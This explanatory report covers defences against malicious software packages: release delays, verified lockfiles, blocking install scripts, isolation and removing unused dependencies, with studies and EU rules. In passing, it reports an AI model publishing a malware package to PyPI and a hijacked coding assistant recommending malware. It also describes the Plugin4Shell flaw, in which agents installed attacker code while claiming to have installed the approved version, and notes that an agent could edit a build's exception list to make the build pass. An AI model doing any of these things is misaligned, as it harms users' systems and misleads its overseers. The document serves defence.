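A release delay helps with hijacked packages. The installer ignores any version newer than a set age, such as three days, and uses an older one. This works because many malicious releases are taken down quickly. PyPI blocked the March 2026 versions of LiteLLM within about two and a half hours. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI was available for roughly an hour, according to Trent, and ran on 15 real systems. A one-day delay would have protected users from both.

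The main package managers have added settings for this:

- pnpm, an alternative to npm, added `minimumReleaseAge` in September 2025.
- pip added `--uploaded-prior-to`, which sets a cut-off date, in January 2026.
- npm added `min-release-age` in February 2026.
- uv, a faster alternative to pip, has a setting called `exclude-newer`.

All four were optional when they were introduced, so they protected only people who turned them on.

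Delaying installation of new releases gives security companies time to find malware, even if every developer waits, because the companies scan releases themselves. But it won't help if the malware stays hidden for longer than the delay. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for about five weeks before Freund found it, and some PromptMink packages stayed on npm for months. An attacker who registers a package name that an LLM invented can also wait until the package is old enough to pass the delay.

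Delaying new releases also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in `requests`, a three-day delay gives them three more days to exploit it. Teams need a way to let urgent fixes through.

### Locking versions and checking hashes

A lockfile keeps the installer from picking up new releases automatically. It usually also records a hash of each package file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The installer hashes each download and stops if the result doesn't match the recorded hash. In Python, `pip` does this for every package if the developer uses `--require-hashes`.

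A lockfile protects against a later change to a package but not against a bad first choice. If PACKAGE_X was malicious when the developer created the lockfile, the file records the malicious version and its hash, and every colleague who installs from it gets the same malware. The lockfile also preserves old flaws.

A coding agent can accidentally undo a lockfile's protection if it adds a package or regenerates the file to fix an error, because the new lockfile may contain versions that nobody has checked. Reviewers often skip lockfile changes because they are long and look automatically generated, but new transitive dependencies first appear in those changes.

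### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A pinned version protects a user only if the installer verifies what it received. *Plugin4Shell*, published by AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, which all skipped this check. AIR sells protection for agent plugins.

Plugins give an agent new abilities and run with the same access to files and systems as the agent. Users get them from marketplaces. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact version of the code. The agent is then supposed to install only that version.

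The agents asked Git, the program that manages the code's versions, for the right hash. But Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git also allows a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit share the same string, Git chooses the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore do the following:

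1. Create a branch whose name is the approved hash.
2. Put malicious code in that branch and make it the repository's default.
3. Wait for an agent to install or update the plugin.

The agent would install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI did download the right commit, but a default branch called `FETCH_HEAD` could make it switch to the wrong code afterwards.

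The repair is to ask Git which commit it actually delivered, and stop if it's the wrong one. In a shell script, that could look like this:

```
git checkout "$APPROVED"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$APPROVED" || exit 1
```

Even careful users were at risk. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that somebody had installed long before. The marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem because the mistake was in the agents. AIR points out that a marketplace could accept only code hosts that forbid such branch names, but this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

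The attacker does need control of the plugin's repository, which is not hard to get because people abandon or rename their accounts. AIR's earlier research describes takeovers of the repositories behind 925 agent skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

AIR built working exploits in May 2026 and reported the flaw in June. Claude Code version 2.1.179 and Codex version 0.146.0 fixed it. Constantin reported on 21 September that Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. Anyone using an unpatched version can't rely on its pinned plugins.

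Package hashes in a lockfile don't have this weakness, because the installer calculates them from the downloaded file. The agents in Plugin4Shell used the hash only as a label for what to download.

### Installing without running the package's code

A malicious package can be harmless on a disk if nothing runs it. npm users can turn off install scripts with the `ignore-scripts` setting, but npm 11, released in December 2024, still ran them by default. pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in version 10, released in January 2025, and lets a project approve the packages that need them.

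In Python, the risk during installation comes from source distributions. Users can block these with `--only-binary :all:` in `pip` or `--no-build` in `uv`. Neither option is on by default, because some packages are available only as source and would fail to install with it.

Blocking install scripts removes a route that attackers often use, but a package can still run when a program imports it or when Python starts, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 did. If the web-page script still imports PACKAGE_X, blocking install scripts only delays the attack until the developer runs that script.

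### Limiting what the code can reach

The last measure limits the damage if the other checks fail. A developer can install and run generated code in a container or a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer. Trent recommends running coding agents this way, with fewer permissions and without access to cloud credentials or long-lived tokens. PACKAGE_X could still run, but there would be little for it to steal.

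A Python virtual environment keeps one project's packages apart from another's. The packages' code can still read the developer's files and passwords, so a virtual environment is not a substitute.

Trent recounts a September 2026 report by the security company Mandiant about an intrusion at a software company. An attacker took over a developer's session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious PyPI package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens and other secrets, and the attacker used a worm to spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. If the package had run in an environment without those tokens, the attacker would have needed another way into the repositories.

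A machine that runs suspicious packages to examine them shouldn't hold credentials for anything else. One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package was a security company's package scanner. The malware stole credentials from the scanner, and those credentials gave access to more of the company's systems.

Isolation also has gaps. An agent often needs internet access to download packages, and malware can use the same connection to send out data. Many developers share the project folder between the container and their main computer. If malware adds commands to a coding tool's settings in that folder, as the Miasma worm did, those commands could later run outside the container. And if PACKAGE_X stays in the manifest, it will eventually reach the server where the finished program runs, which usually has real passwords and customer data.

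A team would therefore do best to combine checks that fail for different reasons. An allowlist combined with a release delay covers more threats than a pair of name lookups, and isolation limits the damage from any bad package that gets through. Removing packages the program doesn't need leaves fewer to check. The table shows what each measure does about an unregistered name, a package an attacker created, and a genuine package an attacker has hijacked.

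| Check | Name nobody owns | Attacker's own package | Hijacked release of a genuine package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting the model to real names | Stops it in the commands it monitors | Only if the list is older than the package | No |
| Retraining the model | Makes it less common | Reduces suggestions of invented names | No |
| Registry lookup | Stops it | No | No |
| Scoring the package's details | Stops it if combined with a lookup | Sometimes, if the package looks new or incomplete | Rarely |
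| List of known malware | No | Once somebody has reported it | Once somebody has reported it |
| Allowlist | Stops it | Stops it unless somebody approves it | Only if the list also fixes versions |
| Release delay | No | If somebody finds it during the delay | If somebody finds it during the delay |
| Lockfile with verified hashes | No | No, if it was there when the file was made | Stops it if the file records an earlier version |
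| No code at installation | No | Stops only code that runs at installation | Stops only code that runs at installation |
| Isolation without secrets | Not needed | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

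## How is stray code removed, and what does removal gain?

To remove PACKAGE_X completely, a developer has to delete it from the web-page script, the manifest, any lockfile and the installed environment. The import line should go first, because the usual tools for finding unused packages count any import as a use and won't report PACKAGE_X while that line remains.

### Cleaning up the script

Suppose the script is called `fetch.py`, the lockfile is `requirements.lock`, and the packages are in a virtual environment in the folder `.venv`. These commands do most of the work:

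```
ruff check --select F401 --fix fetch.py
deptry .
uv pip compile requirements.txt -o requirements.lock
rm -rf .venv
python -m venv .venv
.venv/bin/pip install -r requirements.lock
```

The first command runs Ruff, a linter, which checks source code for mistakes without running it. Ruff finds that `fetch.py` imports PACKAGE_X but never uses it, and deletes the import line. If the developer stops here, the package's files remain on the disk, and a `.pth` file among them would still run whenever Python starts. The manifest also still lists the package, so colleagues who set up the project will install it.

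`deptry` now reports PACKAGE_X as unused. The developer deletes its manifest line by hand, then runs the third command to rebuild the lockfile. `uv` keeps the locked versions of the remaining packages where it can, so the new lockfile should contain fewer packages and no new version numbers, and any version that has changed needs an explanation.

The last three commands delete the environment and build a new one from the lockfile. `pip uninstall PACKAGE_X` would be quicker, but it leaves behind PACKAGE_X's dependencies. `pip` and `deptry` are also Python programs, so running either in the old environment would trigger PACKAGE_X's `.pth` file. If the package looks suspicious, the developer should delete the environment before tidying the files. In JavaScript, `npm ci` deletes the installed packages and reinstalls from the lockfile in one step.

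Build servers often cache installed packages between builds to save time, so copies of a removed package may remain there. A thorough clean-up therefore includes clearing the cache. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026), a study of projects on the build service Travis CI, found unused dependencies in the caches of 27% of them.

### How the tools decide that something is unused

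A linter such as Ruff checks whether the name each import creates is used in the rest of the file, but not what the import does. Importing Python's `readline` module, for instance, lets the user edit a line at an `input` prompt with the arrow keys and bring back earlier entries, even if the script never calls the module. If the web-page script contained `import readline`, Ruff would report it as unused, and deleting it would remove these features from the address prompt.

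Programmers can mark such an import with the comment `# noqa: F401`, which makes Ruff ignore it. The same comment would hide PACKAGE_X from Ruff, so a reviewer should ask for a reason whenever a model adds it.

Dependency checkers make similar mistakes with whole packages. `depcheck`, a common tool for JavaScript, searches the source code for import statements and reports any package in the manifest that they don't name. But as *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages* explains, many JavaScript programs load packages with an ordinary function, `require()`, and can compute the package's name at run time. `depcheck` can't find a name that isn't written in the code. Plugins cause the same problem in Python. The test runner `pytest` finds plugins by searching the installed packages, so a project can depend on a plugin it never imports.

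DepClean, a tool for Java, examines compiled code instead. It treats a package as used if the program calls any part of it, directly or through another package. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020), by DepClean's creators Soto-Valero, Harrand and colleagues, describes how they proposed its removals to real projects. They mistakenly told the developers of Checkstyle, a code checker, that they could drop `junit-jupiter-engine`. DepClean had missed that package's use because programs usually load it by reflection, a Java feature for finding code by name at run time.

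Another approach is to run the program and record which files it opens. DepPrune, the tool behind the CommonJS study, does this with a project's tests. If the program never opens any of a package's files, DepPrune removes the package, rebuilds the project and runs the tests again. This method handles names that a program computes as it runs, but its results depend on what the tests cover. Of the 120 direct dependencies that DepPrune reported as unused, 23 handled command-line tasks such as reading the user's input. Unit tests often leave out such tasks, so some of those packages may be needed.

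### Finding dead code with a model

Linters find unused imports easily but have trouble with code that can never run because its condition is always false:

```python
a = sorted(numbers)
if a[0] > a[-1]:
    send_report()
```

The first item of a sorted list can't be greater than the last, so the program never sends the report. A tool can detect this only if it accounts for what sorting does.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCE-LLM*, used two language models to find and remove such code. The smaller one, CodeBERT, estimates the probability f(C) that a piece of code C contains unused code, and does the same for unreachable code. The system then deletes one line at a time and repeats the estimate:

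```
score of line i = max( f(C) − f(C without line i), 0 )
```

If the probability falls sharply, the deleted line was probably dead. For lines that start with `if` or `while`, the system hides the condition instead, because deleting the whole line would change how the rest of the code works. The suspicious lines then go to the larger model, which the researchers fine-tuned from Qwen2-7B. It makes the final decision, explains it and writes a corrected version of the code.

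DCE-LLM achieved F1 scores of 94.0% for unused code and 96.7% for unreachable code, compared with 41.0% and 64.0% for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of dead code that a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

For unused code, Chen and colleagues took the correct answers from two existing tools, Vulture for Python and IntelliJ IDEA for Java. DCE-LLM's result therefore shows only how well it learned to imitate those tools, and it couldn't outscore them. Running Vulture is a simpler way to find unused imports in Python.

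DCE-LLM's result for unreachable code is more useful. The researchers inserted 62 kinds of unreachable code into short programs from programming contests, and IntelliJ recognised only 18. They kept 30 kinds out of the training data for testing. It's harder to say how well DCE-LLM would do on the dead code that models write, since these examples were artificial.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show whether current models need this kind of help. CodeBERT also processes only 512 tokens at a time, too few to check whether another file calls a function. DCE-LLM would probably find `import PACKAGE_X` in the web-page script, but it doesn't examine manifests.

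### How much can a project remove?

Removing unneeded code or packages is called debloating. Soto-Valero and colleagues ran DepClean on 9,639 Java packages with a total of 723,444 dependencies, including transitive ones. DepClean classed 75.1% of these dependencies as unused. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* correctly reports this human baseline for Java as a share of dependencies, while Vangala and Malik incorrectly describe it as a share of packages.

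A better baseline for agents is the share of direct dependencies that go unused. The study's 2.7% is easy to misread because it is the share of all dependencies that are both direct and unused. Of the packages' 44,488 direct dependencies, 19,673 (44%) were unused. Vangala and Malik's agents left only about 5% unused in Java, but the agents' projects were new, and the two studies tested for use in different ways.

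In the 91 JavaScript packages of the CommonJS study, DepPrune identified 50.6% of the 50,488 installed dependencies as unused. After it removed those dependencies, all the tests still passed. The researchers chose packages with unusually thorough tests, which makes the result more reliable but less typical.

In the same study, deleting the 120 unused direct dependencies from the projects' manifests also removed 4,167 indirect ones. The effect varied widely between projects. Deleting one line in `podcast-search` removed 680 of 681 packages, while deleting two lines in `hoodie-server` removed only those two packages out of 479. Overall, the manifest edits removed about a sixth of the unused packages. Most of the others came with packages that the projects did use, and npm has no built-in way to remove them properly.

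Some tools also remove the unused parts of a package. In *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode*, Soto-Valero, Durieux and colleagues (2020) ran the tests of Java libraries and recorded which code ran. They combined four recording tools because each missed some code the library needed. Their tool, JDBL, then deleted everything that hadn't run, rebuilt the library and repeated the tests.

JDBL succeeded with 211 of the 395 library versions in the collection. In those, it removed 68.3% of the bytecode (the compiled form of Java code) and 20.3% of the dependencies. The researchers then put the reduced libraries into other people's programs. Of the programs whose tests used the library, 81.5% still compiled and passed their tests. The rest failed, probably because they relied on features that the library's own tests didn't cover.

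### Does a smaller program have a smaller attack surface?

A program's attack surface is the parts of it that an attacker could try to exploit. In *The Used, the Bloated, and the Vulnerable*, Ponta, Fischer and colleagues (2021) measured how far debloating, or removing unused code, reduces the attack surface of a commercial program from SAP, the software company where they worked. The program handles energy data and is written in Java. Its outside packages contained 2,725 classes, the units into which Java code is divided. Three debloating tools, one of them run in two configurations, kept between 1 and 12 of those classes, and all 446 of the program's tests still passed.

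The reduced program would still have failed in use, because every tool had removed a class it needed, one that Java finds through a configuration file. None of the tests depended on that class. When the researchers told one tool to keep it, the tool also kept the code that the class relies on, about 1,590 classes in all. The real reduction was therefore about 40% rather than over 99%.

The tools also removed one unused class with a known flaw. This is a small gain, because a flaw in unused code is usually hard to reach.

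### When removal breaks the program

A tool can also delete something important without causing an obvious failure. In *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools*, Klauke, Ponta and colleagues (2025) tested three tools on 59 small cases covering 13 Java features. All three removed necessary code when a program chose its classes at run time. ProGuard, the most aggressive, made mistakes with seven features, and in four of those the program still ran but behaved differently. A Java class can replace a method it inherits, and if a tool deletes the replacement, Java uses the inherited method without warning. If the replacement contained a security check, the program would lose that check.

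In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) found more serious damage in C programs. They chose 11 programs, including the web server nginx and `rm`, the standard command for deleting files. For each program, two researchers independently worked out by hand which code it needed for one task. They then compared the results with the output of debloating tools.

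The table gives averages for seven tools. The first four averages are shares of lines and the last three are shares of functions, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The researchers examined an eighth tool, RAZOR, only by inspecting examples.

| Tool | How it decides what to keep | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blade | Runs tests | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Runs tests | 73% | 10% |
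| Cov | Runs tests | 55% | 24% |
| Cov_A | Runs tests and analyses the code | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Analyses the code | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Analyses the code | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Analyses the code | 0% | 80% |

In the worst case, Blade removed 94% of the lines a program needed. The tools that rely on tests often deleted error handling, because tests rarely make a disk fail or fill up. Blade also removed the locks in `sort` that stop two parts of the program from changing the same data at once. Tests can easily miss this, since the problem appears only with certain timing. Chisel removed checks that stop `rm` from deleting files when its information about the folder is invalid.

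Partly removed features can be dangerous too. Cov_A reduced the compression program `gzip` to a version that should only decompress files, but left some of the compression code in place. A user who tried to compress a file with this version would lose the original and get no compressed copy. Blade removed the code that makes `rm` skip the entries for the current and parent folders. When Blade tested the altered `rm`, it deleted the `/bin` folder in Blade's own container.

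These tools cut individual lines and functions out of programs with thousands of lines. Removing PACKAGE_X is much simpler, because it takes out a whole package that a four-line script never mentions, and the developer can restore it by putting two lines back. The C results are therefore a weak argument for keeping PACKAGE_X, though they are a good reason not to let a tool trim code inside `requests`.

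### What does removing 20 packages gain?

Suppose a project installs 100 packages, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The 0.1% is only an illustration, not a measured rate. With p for this chance and n for the number of packages, the calculation is:

```
chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − p)^n

100 packages:  1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%
 80 packages:  1 − 0.999^80  = 7.7%
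```

Removing 20 packages lowers the yearly chance by 1.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. When p is this small, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of packages removed.

The formula assumes that the packages are independent, meaning that compromising one doesn't make another more likely to be compromised. But an attacker who steals one maintainer's account may be able to alter every package that person publishes. The formula also gives every package the same risk, although a little-known package with one maintainer may be an easier target than a famous one. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for the 20 unneeded packages. The other 80 keep their independent 0.1% risk throughout.

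| Assumption about the 20 packages | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, 0.1% each | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Independent, 0.3% each | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| One account controls all 20, with a 0.1% chance of theft | 7.8% | 7.7% |

If the same account controls all 20 packages, an attacker gets either all of them or none, so together they add no more risk than a single package. Removing all 20 then lowers the yearly chance of a compromise by only about 0.1 percentage points, and removing just some of them doesn't lower it at all. The gain is much larger if the packages are riskier than average.

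The calculation uses the number of packages that disappear from the installation. Deleting 20 manifest lines could remove barely 20 packages or many more. Mens and Decan report that in seven registries, fewer than 17% of the packages that others require received more than 80% of all dependencies. An unneeded package is therefore likely to share some dependencies with packages the project needs, and those will remain after it is removed. The best way to measure the gain is to count the entries that leave the lockfile.

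A compromise harms the project only if the team installs the bad release, which a lockfile or a release delay may prevent.

### Is it worth the effort?

Leaving stray code alone can be reasonable. Even on the standard assumptions, removing it brings only a modest gain, and the 80 remaining packages still carry most of the risk. Many unused imports, such as `import os`, don't involve an outside package, so deleting them only makes the script tidier. A team with limited time might do better to set up a release delay, which protects the packages it uses.

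Removal may also come too late. If PACKAGE_X's install script has already stolen passwords, the developer has to replace every password and key the script could have read, and look for anything it left behind, such as the second program that the LiteLLM malware installed in March.

Established projects also have to be careful about removing packages they don't use, because other people's software may rely on them. When Soto-Valero and colleagues proposed removing the HTML checker `jtidy` from Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, the developers found a Jenkins plugin that depended on it. One of them wrote that "the project values compatibility more than removal of unused dependencies". Across all the projects in the study, developers accepted 14 of the 15 answered proposals to remove direct dependencies. They accepted only four of eight to exclude transitive ones, partly because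 they would have to maintain the exclusion lists.

These objections are much weaker for newly generated code. Nobody else's software depends on the web-page script yet, and the developer can run the linter and correct the manifest before installing anything, so if PACKAGE_X is malicious, its install script never runs. Removal gets harder with time, and few projects seem to do it later. *Dependency-Induced Waste in Continuous Integration* (Weeraddana, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2024) cites a study of 435 Java projects in which 89.2% of the unused direct dependencies stayed unused in every later version.

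The calculation also leaves out some benefits. When a team removes a package, it no longer has to review that package, its updates or its dependencies. The team also has fewer maintainers to trust, including people who may take over a package years later, as happened with `event-stream`. With fewer lockfile changes to read, reviewers are more likely to notice a strange one.

To measure part of this burden, Weeraddana and colleagues studied 20,743 commits from 1,487 JavaScript projects. Each commit updated only the manifest and made a server build and test the project again. Updates to unused packages took up 55.9% of the build time, or 3,427 hours. Automated update tools accounted for 93% of this waste, and most of the waste came from unused development tools.

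The study is about wasted build time and doesn't report any attacks. But a server that builds a project after such an update normally installs the new release, so a hijacked version could run there even though the project doesn't use the package. Build servers often hold the credentials for publishing software. Weeraddana and colleagues propose skipping these builds, which would have saved 68% of the wasted time. Deleting the unused packages would save the time and also remove the exposure.

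Teams can make this check automatic. After the false alarm at Checkstyle, its developers asked for options to make DepClean ignore listed packages and fail the build if it finds an unused dependency. The researchers added both. With a similar rule, a coding agent couldn't deliver the web-page script until somebody had removed PACKAGE_X or written down why it should stay. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list of exceptions, since that would be the easiest way to make the build pass.

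### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to ensure that products are "designed, developed and produced to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces" (Annex I). The Act covers most software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. It would apply to a commercial app that contains the web-page script, but not to a script that someone writes for their own use. As adopted, its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

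The requirement doesn't mention unused code or dependencies, and how it applies depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks. One unused import is therefore not automatically a violation, but a manufacturer that ships hundreds of unneeded packages would find it harder to argue that it had limited the attack surface.

Other parts of the Act create more work for manufacturers that keep unneeded packages. Manufacturers must take due care when they use other people's components, and must deal with flaws in the product, including its components, throughout its support period. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, a list of components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. If PACKAGE_X ships with the product as a direct dependency, the manufacturer must list it and keep checking it for flaws, even though the product never uses it.
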